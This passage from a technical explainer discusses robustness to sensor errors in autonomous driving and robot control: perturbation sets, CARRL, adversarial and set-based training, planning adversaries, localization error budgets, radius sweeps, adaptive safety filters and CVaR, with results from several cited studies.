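The researchers found a similar pattern in a simpler simulation of a vehicle moving in a plane, run at six error radii from 0 to 0.5. Neither new filter allowed a collision at any radius. R-CBF-QP had no collisions up to 0.2 but failed increasingly often from 0.3 up. R-CBF with a setting of 1.0 was slow to reach the goal even when the errors were small.

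Zero collisions in 1,000 flights is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.3%. The errors were also random and stayed constant throughout each flight. An adversary would choose the most harmful error in the set, and a drifting sensor's error would change during the flight. The NMR-CBF also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of errors.

The trial on a four-legged robot tested the NMR-CBF against errors that grew. The robot had to pass two obstacles using only its own estimate of how far it had walked, which fell short of the true distance by up to 18%. The researchers also shifted its sideways position estimate by 15 cm, and they let the filter's error limits grow during each run to cover the drift. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten runs with the NMR-CBF, but with the standard filter it hit the first obstacle once and the second twice. If the two filters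 were equally good, all three collisions would occur with the standard one by chance about one time in ten, so the trial supports the simulations but is too small to be conclusive.

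## Using the set in a learned driving policy

A learned *policy* is a neural network that turns each observation into an action. No engineer specifies how it weighs distance against speed, so it is hard to predict how small errors in the observation might change its actions. When Zhang and colleagues let an attacker change each pixel of the video game Pong by 1/255 of its range, a standard policy's score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. A designer can guard against such errors by using the perturbation set while the policy runs, while it trains, or both.

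### The state-adversarial decision process

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues add an adversary ν, which is limited to a perturbation set *B*(*s*). Each step of their *state-adversarial* decision process runs as follows:

1. The world is in the true state *s*.
2. The adversary picks an observation *ŝ* = ν(*s*) from *B*(*s*).
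3. The policy π sees only *ŝ* and takes action *a* with probability π(*a*|*ŝ*).
4. The reward and the next state follow from *s* and *a*.

For a fixed policy, the value under the most harmful adversary satisfies

*V*(*s*) = min over *ŝ* in *B*(*s*) of Σₐ π(*a*|*ŝ*) Σₛ′ *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)]

Here *p* is the probability of reaching state *s*′, *R* is the reward, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess converges to the correct *V*. In a small problem, a designer can therefore calculate how badly a given policy could do.

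Finding the best policy is harder. An ordinary decision process always has a policy that is best in every state, and this policy never needs to choose at random. Neither is true once an adversary controls the observations. Suppose a car is too close to an obstacle to stop and has to steer around it. The obstacle is on the left or the right, and the adversary can report either side. A policy that trusts the report always crashes. One that always steers right succeeds only if the obstacle is on the left, and one that always steers left succeeds only if it is on the right. Choosing at random succeeds half the time in both cases, which no fixed choice can do. But when the obstacle is on the left, always steering right does better than choosing at random, so no policy is best in both states.

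This result applies to *stationary* policies, which use only the current observation and follow the same rule at every step. Memory can help. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) simulated an agent moving on a grid, where the agent's reported position could be off by one cell. The adversary repeatedly drove a memoryless agent into a trap, but a controller with eight memory states scored almost perfectly against the same adversary.

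Even without an optimal policy, the 2020 paper bounds how much a given policy can lose:

largest loss ≤ α × largest *D*(π(·|*s*), π(·|*ŝ*)), with α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × *R*max

*D* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the policy gives to any group of actions after seeing *s* and after seeing *ŝ*. *R*max is the largest reward or penalty in one step. If the policy acts almost the same way across the whole set, the adversary can do little damage.

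The bound is too loose to use as a safety margin. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800. The total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100, so no loss can exceed 200, and the bound adds information only if *D* is below about 1%. A policy that ignores its observations has a *D* of zero, so the adversary cannot reduce its reward, but the policy may still drive into obstacles. Training therefore has to reward good driving as well as consistency.

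### Bounding the network's values while driving

CARRL, the algorithm of Everett and colleagues, applies the max-min rule to a network that has already been through ordinary training. The network outputs a value for each of a fixed list of actions. CARRL then works in six steps:

1. For each input, form the interval from the reading minus its radius to the reading plus its radius.
2. Pass the intervals through the first layer. Each unit computes a weighted sum, so the ends of the intervals determine its range.
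3. Apply the activation function, here a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a unit's range includes both, enclose the ReLU between two parallel straight lines.
4. Repeat for the remaining layers. For each action, this gives a linear function of the inputs that is never above the network's value anywhere in the set.
5. Find the minimum of that function over the set using the dual norm, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the action's value.
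6. Take the action with the highest lower bound.

The straight lines in step 3 keep the calculation fast but make the bound pessimistic. Suppose one unit computes max(0, *z*), where *z* is the 0.25 m margin left by late braking, plus or minus the distance error. If *z* ranges from *l* to *u* and this range includes zero, the lower line is *uz*/(*u* − *l*).

| Distance radius | Range of *z* | True minimum of the unit | CARRL's lower bound |
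|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.05 to 0.45 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| 1 m | −0.75 to 1.25 m | 0 | −0.47 m |
| 3 m | −2.75 to 3.25 m | 0 | −1.49 m |

The unit never outputs a negative number, but its lower bound falls further below zero as the radius grows. This loosens the bounds in later layers too, so a large radius can make every action look bad.

Everett and colleagues compared CARRL with a slower method that computes tighter bounds, and the two chose the same action in more than 99% of steps for radii below 0.1. A decision took 1.85 ms with CARRL and 0.30 ms with the network alone, although both networks in their main tests were small.

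CARRL also certifies that the value lost by not knowing the true state is at most the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen one. In the earlier braking example, late braking is worth at most 1 and braking at once is worth 0, so choosing to brake at once loses at most 1. The certificate relies on the network's values, which Everett and colleagues assume training has made correct. If the network overvalues a dangerous action everywhere in the set, CARRL will choose and certify that action.

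### Why this is not the same as enlarging the obstacle

A simpler defence is to enlarge the obstacle by the radius and leave the policy unchanged. For a stopped obstacle straight ahead, the result is the same. With a radius of 1 m, the car brakes for an obstacle at 39 m with either defence.

The two methods differ when the other road user moves. An enlarged pedestrian occupies every possible position at once, whereas CARRL evaluates a pedestrian of normal size in one position at a time. The network's values also reflect what that pedestrian is likely to do next, such as stepping aside. In the examples that Everett and colleagues plotted, enlarging the other agent in the network's input gave every action a lower value than CARRL's bound did, so it was the more cautious method, even though CARRL's bounds are themselves pessimistic. Enlarging an obstacle also doesn't account for an error in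 its speed, whereas CARRL can give speed its own perturbation radius.

### The pedestrian simulations

Everett and colleagues developed CARRL for a simulated robot that moved at 1 m/s, a walking pace, and chose among 11 changes of heading. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. One other agent walked straight towards its own goal without giving way, and the robot's only wrong readings were of that agent's position.

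Without CARRL, collisions rose sharply as the errors grew. CARRL reduced collisions and raised the reward at radii of up to about 0.1 m. Beyond about 0.2 m, the robot became too cautious, as described earlier, and at 2.0 m it ran away.

The radius with the highest reward closely tracked the radius of the attack. The link was weaker with random noise, because the attack always produced an error on the edge of its set, while most random errors fell well inside. The same pattern appeared when the policy balanced a pole on a cart. An attack of radius 0.075 cut the score from 200 to 105, and CARRL with a radius of 0.1 restored it to 200. With random noise, the best radius was smaller than the largest error. A designer who cares about average reward under random noise would therefore choose a smaller radius than a designer who needs a guarantee.

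CARRL also gave some protection when the other agent actively tried to hit the robot, although it was not designed for this. A larger position radius reduced collisions because the robot stayed farther away from the other agent. Reward improved less than it did with wrong readings, and the guarantee does not cover this case. Since the robot moved at walking pace, the radii in metres do not carry over to a car at 15 m/s.

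### Training with the set

Training can make the network itself less sensitive to errors. In *adversarial training*, an attack algorithm searches the set for a harmful observation and the policy learns from the result. In *set-based training*, the software calculates a bound for the whole set and adds it to the quantity that training minimises. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 version is

loss = ordinary loss + κ × Σ max over *ŝ* in *B*(*s*) of ‖μ(*ŝ*) − μ(*s*)‖²

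Here μ(*s*) is the policy's average action in state *s*, and the sum runs over the states visited in training. The weight κ sets how much consistency matters. An ordinary search might miss the maximum, so the software computes an upper bound on it, using linear bounds on each unit much as CARRL does. Lowering the upper bound also limits the true maximum.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated walking robots. The table gives the average reward per run. The adversarially trained policies were attacked in half of their training steps.

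| Robot | Training | No attack | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | Standard | 3,168 | 734 |
| | Adversarial | 174 | 42 |
| | Set-based | 3,704 | 1,224 |
| Walker (two legs) | Standard | 4,620 | 914 |
| | Adversarial | −11 | −12 |
| | Set-based | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | Standard | 5,271 | 884 |
| | Adversarial | 234 | 98 |
| | Set-based | 6,401 | 4,690 |

Simple adversarial training prevented these robots from learning to walk at all. Set-based training made them much more robust with little or no loss of performance when there was no attack, and the humanoid walked better. Replacing the guaranteed bound with a randomised search for the maximum worked about as well overall and better on the humanoid, which scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under attack. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the policy consistent rather than from the guarantee.

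Too much consistency is harmful. In the 2021 paper, raising κ to 1.0 cut the hopper's reward without attack to 1,436.

Resisting an attack does not prove that a policy is safe. One Pong policy was trained to act consistently using a search for harmful errors, instead of a bound on the effect of all permitted errors. It kept its perfect score of 21 under attack, but the researchers could not prove that even one of its actions would stay the same under every permitted error.

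| | CARRL at run time | Adversarial training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the set is used | In every decision | In the attacks during training | In the training loss |
| Extra computing while driving | About 1.5 ms in the pedestrian test | None | None |
| What it can prove | A lower bound on the network's value for each action | Nothing | How far the action can change in the states checked |
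| Changing the radius | Takes effect at once | Needs new training | Needs new training |
| Main weakness | Bounds become pessimistic at large radii | Misses errors that the training attack does not find | Large sets can make the policy perform badly |

### Attacks that plan ahead

Adversarial training prepares a policy only for the attacks used in training, and a simple attack can be much less dangerous than the worst case. Suppose an attacker can shift the reported distance to an obstacle by 1 m and always chooses the error that changes the car's current command the most. This attacker may subtract 1 m and make the car brake hard, which is uncomfortable but keeps the car away from the obstacle. An attacker who plans for a collision would instead add 1 m at every step. Each command would look almost normal, but the car would eventually be too close to the obstacle to stop.

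Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed how to find such attacks. If the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process in which its action is the observation it reports and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the adversary using only the states and rewards, without access to the internals of the policy's network.

On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the standard policy earned a reward of 5,687 without an attack. The strongest earlier attack reduced this to 268 by making the robot stand almost still. The trained adversary reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

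Some policies trained against a weaker attack, which picked each error using the network's own estimate of future reward, did worse than policies with no defence. Under the strongest of six attacks, the hopper trained this way earned a reward of 291, compared with 636 for the undefended policy, and the walker earned 733, compared with 1,086.

The paper's own method, ATLA, alternates between training the policy and training the adversary, so the attack improves along with the defence. The best version also used a policy with memory of past observations and a consistency term like the one above.

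| Policy for the Ant robot | No attack | Strongest of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5,687 | −872 |
| Standard with memory | 5,696 | −513 |
| Trained against the weaker attack | 3,469 | −672 |
| Set-based training | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,612 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and consistency term | 5,359 | 3,765 |

Memory alone achieved little, probably because a policy trained without false readings doesn't learn to recognise them. Combining all three gave a reward of 3,765 under attack and reduced the reward without an attack by 6%. How well these results measure the policies' safety depends on how strong the six attacks were. The tests with slowly changing errors showed that a defence can work against one pattern of errors and fail against another.

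### A left turn against a planning adversary

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies a planning adversary to driving. The paper tests its method, IGCARL, on a left turn across oncoming traffic in the traffic simulator SUMO. The policy's inputs are the car's speed and heading, and the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles. Its output is an acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s².

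IGCARL's adversary receives a reward only when the car crashes. Fan and colleagues criticise earlier adversaries that minimise the car's reward, because that reward also includes things like speed, and an adversary can lower it by slowing the car down. At each time step, IGCARL's adversary chooses a target acceleration for the car. It then makes 50 small adjustments to the readings, staying within the permitted set, to bring the policy's output close to that target.

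The policy trains against this adversary under two constraints. The policy's actions on correct readings must have a low collision risk, as estimated by the adversary's value network. Its action on a false reading must also stay close to its action on the correct one. This second constraint resembles the consistency term in set-based training, but it applies only to the false readings the adversary finds, so it gives no guarantee for the rest of the set.

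The set is a box with a radius, or budget, of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 for every input. The physical error this allows depends on how the software scales its inputs. If a value of 1 stood for 100 m, a budget of 0.05 would allow a distance error of 5 m.

IGCARL was compared with six other methods over 200 simulated turns per condition. PPO, SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. SAC_Lag and FNI are also designed to avoid unsafe actions but do not account for false readings. DARRL, the strongest earlier method under attack, trains against an adversary that picks the worst error one step at a time. The table shows how often the car completed the turn without a collision.

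| Budget | SAC | SAC_Lag | FNI | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 98.5% | 90.4% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 35.4% | 16.8% | 50.3% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 4.8% | 7.0% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

Fan and colleagues report that IGCARL raises the success rate by at least 27.9%. That figure is the relative gain over DARRL at a budget of 0.05, or 19 percentage points. At 0.03 the relative gain is 30.1%, but this comparison is less certain because DARRL's results had a standard deviation of 23 points. At 0.01, IGCARL did slightly worse than DARRL and standard SAC. Without an attack, IGCARL completed every turn at an average of 12.57 m/s, about 4% slower than SAC_Lag, the fastest method.

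Both DARRL and IGCARL did better at a budget of 0.05 than at 0.03. A fixed policy can't do better against the true worst case at the larger budget, because the larger set contains every error in the smaller one. Either the policies differed between budgets or the adversary failed to find the most harmful errors. The true worst-case success rates could therefore be lower than those in the table. IGCARL also had an advantage because it trained against the same kind of adversary that the test used.

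TD3's results show why testing one step at a time is not enough. Perturbing single observations changed TD3's actions less than those of any other baseline. But against the planning adversary at 0.05, TD3 completed only 5.3% of turns. Most of the baselines' collisions in a sample run came 15 to 20 steps into the turn, after many small changes had added up.

At the largest budget, IGCARL crashed in 12.8% of attacked turns. That is far less often than the other methods, but a car with this crash rate still needs a separate safety check.

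### Three radii

A learned policy involves up to three radii, and the right value for one need not suit the others.

The *training radius* limits how large the errors are in the policy's training. It can be too large for the policy to learn anything useful. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of image classifiers for a mobile robot, which were trained at several radii and all attacked at a radius of 8 brightness steps out of 255. A common network, ResNet50, classified 77.0% of attacked images correctly after training at a radius of 4, but only 60.7% after training at 8. A larger network with a more advanced training method did better after training at 8 than at 4. A designer therefore has to find the training radius by experiment.

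The *run-time radius* is the one CARRL uses for each decision. It should come from calibration data and, unlike the training radius, can change during a drive.

The *test radius* sets the size of the errors in an evaluation, and it should be larger than the other two. If the designer calibrates the distance error at 1 m and also tests at 1 m, the test can't show whether an error of 1.2 m would make the ride slightly less comfortable or cause a crash.

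Using the same radius in training and at run time can count one error twice. Suppose a policy trains with distance errors of up to 1 m and learns to treat a reading of 40 m as a possible 39 m. If CARRL then adds its own 1 m radius at run time, the car behaves as if the obstacle could be at 38 m. Everett and colleagues avoid this by training on exact readings. A designer who combines the two methods should recheck how cautiously the car drives.

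### Does robust training cost robots more than it gains?

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* that robust training makes robots worse at their ordinary work. They built a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network reads hand gestures from a camera, and another uses a lidar scan of 541 distances to choose one of seven movements.

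The lidar network must not drive forward when something is within 20 cm in front of it. The researchers enforced this with a form of set-based training that passes whole sets of scans through the network as intervals. At level 1, the sets contained scans with three neighbouring readings below 20 cm. Level 2 required only one such reading, and level 3 allowed the other readings to be longer.

| Training of the lidar network | Accuracy on validation data | Real-world scenarios completed |
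|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The standard network completed every scenario, but the researchers could construct a scan that made it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The other three networks were provably immune to this but often failed at normal driving. The camera network misread two gestures both with standard training and when trained with errors of one brightness step. When trained with errors of two steps, which people can't see, it misread 18.

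Part of the drop in performance probably comes from the choice of set. A level 3 set fixes one reading below 20 cm and lets each of the other 540 take any value up to 4 m, independently of its neighbours. Almost none of these scans could come from a real room, but the network has to handle all of them. A set limited to realistic scans might have reduced performance less, but the paper does not include that test.

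The 2023 paper tested whether newer techniques had solved the problem. The researchers trained 456 models using larger networks, smoother activation functions, adjusted training settings, the newer vision transformer architecture for images, and a method that also perturbs the network's weights. In one task, a network trained on recorded human driving steered a simulated car from camera images. Most networks with standard training completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road. No network trained with a large perturbation radius drove safely. Adversarial training also made driving much worse in autumn and at night, conditions missing from the training data.

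The result on the gesture task was more encouraging. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, the largest vision transformer improved on both measures when trained with attacks on its inputs and weights.

| Gesture network | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on attacked validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, standard training | 94.1% | 0.8% |
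| Largest transformer, standard training | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Largest transformer, robust training | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The robust network scored about 5 points lower than the best standard one but was far harder to fool. On the lidar task, however, larger networks recovered only a few points, and no network with a safety guarantee reached the 80% accuracy that the physical robot needed. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss in ordinary performance still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

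That conclusion depends on how often a robot meets the errors it trained for. Few robots face deliberate attacks on their camera images, so training for such attacks is hard to justify if it makes the robot perform worse in ordinary use. The same loss would be easier to justify for an error that a car meets every week.

Work on reinforcement learning has found much smaller losses in performance without an attack. Zhang and colleagues' humanoid improved, and the best policy for Ant lost 6%. But the loss varied between robots. On HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, set-based training cut the reward without an attack from 7,117 to 3,632, while ATLA with memory and the consistency term reached 6,157. Fan and colleagues' car made no fewer successful turns and drove about 4% slower.

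The inputs may explain the difference. Fan and colleagues' policy takes about 20 numbers as input, whereas the simulated car that steered from images took 23,040 pixel values. Allowing an error of the same size in every pixel gives a network far more combinations to resist, few of which resemble rain or dirt. The tests also differed. The left-turn policy was tested at different traffic densities but not with new weather or sensor faults, where Lechner and colleagues found some of the worst losses.

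Training with a perturbation set is therefore more promising for a planner that works from a list of objects than for a network that steers directly from camera images. In either case, the designer should compare the trained policy with a standard one on ordinary drives and in conditions missing from the training data, because tests under attack don't show whether the training has made driving worse in those settings.

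## Deciding how much performance to give up for safety

The recorded errors set a lower limit on the radius of a perturbation set, and the road and the task set an upper one. Between these limits, a designer can do a sweep, running the planner at several radii and measuring how much performance it loses at each.

### From two limits to one radius

1. Find the smallest radius the data allow. For 99% coverage with 95% confidence, this is the largest error in 299 independent recordings.
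2. Find the largest radius at which the car can still do its task, such as keeping to its lane.
3. Write down the rule for choosing a radius before running any tests.
4. Run the planner on the same scenarios at several radii between the limits, and at one radius beyond each limit as a check.
5. Plot collisions against speed or completed trips, apply the rule, and test the chosen radius on new scenarios.

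The upper limit on the radius depends on the task. In the running example, braking late is safe only for a distance radius of up to 0.25 m, whereas braking immediately is safe up to 13.75 m. If the car can't detect obstacles more than 40 m away, the radius also limits how fast it can travel.

| Distance radius | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 18.8 m/s |
| 5 m | 17.7 m/s |
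| 13.75 m | 15.0 m/s |
| 20 m | 12.8 m/s |
| 30 m | 8.4 m/s |

On a road where the car drives at 15 m/s anyway, raising the radius along the road from 1 m to 5 m does not reduce its cruising speed, although the car brakes earlier. The same increase is impossible sideways, where the car has 0.8 m of room on each side. The designer should therefore sweep the radius of each variable separately.

If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, no radius satisfies both. The designer then has to improve the sensors, reduce the speed or restrict where the car drives. Slowing down helps with distance errors. For example, the car could still drive at 12.8 m/s with errors of up to 20 m. Slowing down helps much less with errors in lateral position, because the lane stays the same width.

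A suitable rule might be to choose the radius with the highest average speed among those whose collision rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Each radius then needs 2,995 runs without a collision. The final test on new scenarios matters because the best result in a sweep is partly luck. If five radii all have a true collision rate of 0.2% and each gets 1,000 separate runs, the chance that at least one has no collisions is about 52%.

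### The upper limit from lane width

The car's 0.8 m of clearance has to cover more than positioning errors. The earlier tube calculation reserved 0.25 m for wind, road slope and tyre slip, in addition to the positioning error itself. A heading error of 1.5° moves the corners of a 4.5 m long car sideways by 6 cm. If the map may also misplace the lane lines by 10 cm, the budget is as follows:

| Use of the clearance | Width on each side |
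|---|---|
| Wind, slope and tyre slip | 0.25 m |
| Heading error | 0.06 m |
| Map error (assumed) | 0.10 m |
| Left for positioning error | 0.39 m |

With a position error of 0.39 m, the planner can follow only the exact centre of the lane, so a practical limit would be lower. Uncorrected satellite positioning, which has an error of 1.2 m, would need a lane 5.1 m wide. In the tunnel example, the car would need a new position fix after 7.5 s instead of about 15 s.

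Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, derive such limits from US standards for lane width, curvature and vehicle size. Their figures for passenger cars are:

| Road | Largest sideways error | 95% of sideways errors within | Largest error along the road | Largest heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.57 m | 0.20 m | 1.40 m | 1.5° |
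| Local street | 0.29 m | 0.10 m | 0.29 m | 0.5° |

The 95% figures are much smaller than the bounds because errors beyond the bounds have to be extremely rare. If the errors are Gaussian, a bound of 0.57 m is about 5.6 standard deviations, and only about two readings in 100 million exceed it. A team can check the 95% figure with 59 independent recordings, but it can't collect enough data to check the bound directly. The bound therefore relies on an assumption about the tail of the distribution, and a single wrong landmark match can violate that assumption.

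*Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) applies the same approach to cars that steer and brake under a driver's supervision. It gives two sideways bounds for lane keeping, 0.33 m and 0.72 m, depending on the assumptions about the road and vehicle. The bounds for identifying which lane the car is in are looser, at 1.38 m and 1.77 m.

*Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) objects to a bound based on lane width alone. Human drivers often leave their lane briefly to avoid a small obstacle or a drifting car. The paper proposes a bound that depends on what lies beyond each line, such as the width of the shoulder or the gap between cars in the next lane. A car beside an empty 1 m shoulder could then allow 1 m more error on that side, but only if its perception system correctly detects that the shoulder is empty.

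### A sweep with simulated miniature cars

*Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger, 2025) tested four radii on a simulated miniature car. The car had no map and estimated the track's centre line from camera and depth images. The track extended 25 cm to each side of that line.

The perturbation set contains every centre line that stays within a given distance of the estimated one. The researchers define this distance in centimetres of position instead of as an error in curvature, because a small but lasting curvature error can add up to a large sideways error, while a large but brief one may hardly move the line. At each step, the software randomly alters the estimated road 100 times and discards any version outside the set. The controller then looks for one sequence of commands that would keep the car within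 the boundaries of both the estimated road and the four remaining versions that differ from it most.

To find the lower limit for the radius, the researchers compared estimated and true centre lines over ten drives on each of two tracks. The largest error was 8.8 cm, so they set the radius to 10 cm. They then varied the radius on one track, with ten starting positions per setting.

| Radius | Mean deviation from the true centre line | Largest deviation per lap, averaged | Largest deviation overall | Mean speed |
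|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 6.2 cm | 17.9 ± 2.2 cm | 22.6 cm | 1.48 m/s |
| 10 cm | 5.6 cm | 17.0 ± 1.4 cm | 19.0 cm | 1.47 m/s |
| 15 cm | 5.8 cm | 17.2 ± 2.2 cm | 21.6 cm | 1.45 m/s |
| 20 cm | 5.2 cm | 15.5 ± 3.0 cm | 22.4 cm | 1.45 m/s |

A controller that treated the estimated road as exact averaged 1.49 m/s, so the calibrated radius reduced speed by just over 1%. Even the largest radius reduced it by less than 3%.

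The table also shows why the rule has to come first. A designer would choose 10 cm based on the largest deviation overall, 20 cm based on the average of the lap maximums, and 5 cm based on speed alone, although 5 cm is below the lower limit. Only 15 cm is a poor choice by every measure, because 10 cm beats it in every column.

The largest set did not give the smallest deviation. To keep the car on every possible road within 20 cm of the estimate, a controller could let it stray at most 5 cm from the estimated centre line. The estimate was wrong by at most 8.8 cm, so such a controller would have kept the car within about 14 cm of the true centre line. The car strayed by 22.4 cm, so the controller did not protect against the whole set.

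Trisovic and colleagues suggest that a very large set adds roads far from the estimate, which can make the controller's solution worse on difficult parts of the track. One sequence of commands has to suit all five roads, and this becomes harder as they diverge. Five roads also cover a large set less completely than they cover a small one. On the other track, with a 10 cm radius, using ten roads instead of five reduced the largest deviation from 21.1 to 17.6 cm. The average computing time roughly doubled, from 8.1 to 15.8 ms, but stayed within the 33 ms time step. The samples also don't cover errors in the road's position at the starting point, because every sampled road starts at the same point and in the same direction as the estimate.

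Chance may also explain part of the result. The largest deviation overall comes from a single moment in ten drives, and the lap averages for 10 and 20 cm differ by little more than their statistical uncertainty. The centre of the car never left the track at any radius, so the sweep compares safety margins rather than failures. The method has no formal guarantee, and the simulation assumed the car's position was known exactly.

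A radius from simulation may be too small for a real camera. On images from a real one-tenth-scale car, the largest error in the estimated centre line was 29 cm, or 58% of the track's 50 cm half-width, compared with 35% in simulation. The researchers used these images to test only the road estimate, not the driving.

### Doubling a calibrated threshold

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) shows how much performance an oversized set can sacrifice. A world model is a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will see after each action. It represents the scene with internal numbers that have no physical units, so a designer can't specify the set's radius in metres. Instead, the set contains predictions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own prediction stays below a threshold. This divergence measures how much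 two probability distributions differ. The set also excludes predictions unlike anything in the training data.

Seo and Bajcsy set the threshold with 1,000 recorded trajectories and a target coverage of 99%. They then tested a safety filter on a simulated car that moved at 1 m/s near a circular obstacle. In one test, a disturbance randomly reversed the steering. In the other, a disturbance shifted the car's position at up to 0.3 m/s in each direction. Because they knew the true dynamics, they could calculate which states were unsafe.

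| Threshold | Safe states flagged as unsafe, steering reversals | Unsafe states missed, steering reversals | Safe states flagged as unsafe, position pushes | Unsafe states missed, position pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.1% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Calibrated | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Double | 12.6% | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.7% |

With position pushes, doubling the threshold reduced the share of missed unsafe states by about 6 percentage points but flagged almost three quarters of the safe states as unsafe. A filter based on these results would override the planner in most situations where the car was in no danger. With steering reversals, the same change sacrificed far less performance. A designer therefore can't use the change in threshold to predict how much performance a larger set will sacrifice.

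If only the mean of a Gaussian prediction shifts, doubling the threshold allows a shift just 41% larger, because the divergence grows with the square of the shift.

The kinds of predictions the perturbation set allowed mattered as well as its size. When the researchers kept the calibrated threshold but allowed predictions unlike the training data, the filter flagged 76% of safe states in the test with position pushes. The full method still missed some unsafe states, so covering 99% of the recorded errors did not mean that the filter recognised 99% of dangerous states.

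### Radii that adapt while driving

A fixed set has to suit both easy and difficult conditions, whereas an adaptive planner can scale its margins with its uncertainty. Trisovic and colleagues suggest increasing the radius in their own controller when the fitted road matches the camera measurements poorly.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, tested adaptive margins at simulated intersections without traffic lights. Five neural networks estimate the future reward of each action, and the software calculates its uncertainty from how much they disagree and how widely the worst outcomes vary. A safety filter based on a control barrier function then applies a looser condition than the standard one when uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, and a stricter one above it. Beyond the 97.5th percentile, the condition tightens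 twice as fast.

The table gives the results for left turns across dense traffic. A violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules, and a frozen car is one that ran out of time.

| Filter | Turns completed | Violations | Frozen | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 15.5% | 1.2% | 7.5 m/s |
| Fixed | 8.5% | 3.4% | 88.1% | 3.2 m/s |
| Adaptive | 86.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 6.7 m/s |

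The fixed filter had fewer violations per attempt, mostly because the car hardly moved. Per completed turn, the adaptive filter was safer, with one violation for every 11 turns compared with one for every 2.5 with the fixed filter. In lighter traffic, the adaptive filter completed 92.3% of trips and the fixed filter completed 9.2%, with almost the same rate of violations.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of adapting the filter. Li and colleagues tested each type of fixed filter at only one level of strictness, and the car might have frozen less often at another level. The fixed filter also kept the car nearly stationary during training, so the policy had little chance to learn how to cross. Loosening the condition also removes the guarantee that the car stays in the safe region.

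No test included a sensor fault, which could be the most dangerous case for an adaptive set because the planner's confidence depends on perception. If every sensor misses an obstacle, the road looks empty and the planner may reduce its margins when the car needs them. The same could happen if lane detection follows the wrong line, because the fitted road may still match the measurements perfectly.

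Enlarging the set again does not recover the distance the car has already used. Suppose the distance radius has shrunk to 0.2 m, so the planner delays braking. After 0.9 s, the reported distance is 26.5 m and the car needs 26.25 m to stop. If the software then enlarges the radius to 1 m because the obstacle may be that much closer than reported, the car could be 0.75 m short of the distance it needs and hit the obstacle at 3 m/s (11 km/h). With a constant radius of 1 m, the planner would have braked at once and the car would have stopped at least 12.75 m from the obstacle.

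A designer can reduce this danger by never letting the radius fall below the lower limit from calibration and by letting it grow quickly but shrink slowly. The planner can also keep a fallback path that is safe for the full set, as in contingency planning.

### Weighing rare bad outcomes

A risk measure accounts for the probability of each outcome. The most common one in this field is *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

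In the earlier braking example, braking late ends in a collision (−100) in 0.5% of cases and otherwise scores 1. The worst 10% of its outcomes average (0.5 × −100 + 9.5 × 1) ÷ 10 = −4.05. Braking at once scores 0, so a planner that uses this average brakes at once. It would brake late if the probability of a collision fell below about 1 in 1,000, while the average-case planner would brake late below about 1 in 100.

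The result is only as good as the estimated probabilities. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) addresses this by calibrating the risk measure on recorded errors. For CVaR, the method in effect adds the average of the worst 10% of recorded errors to the size of the obstacle, with a small correction for limited data, so the risk measure becomes another way to set a radius. For a one-sided Gaussian error, a radius that covers 90% of cases is 1.28 standard deviations, whereas the average of the worst 10% is 1.75. The difference is larger if extreme errors are more common.

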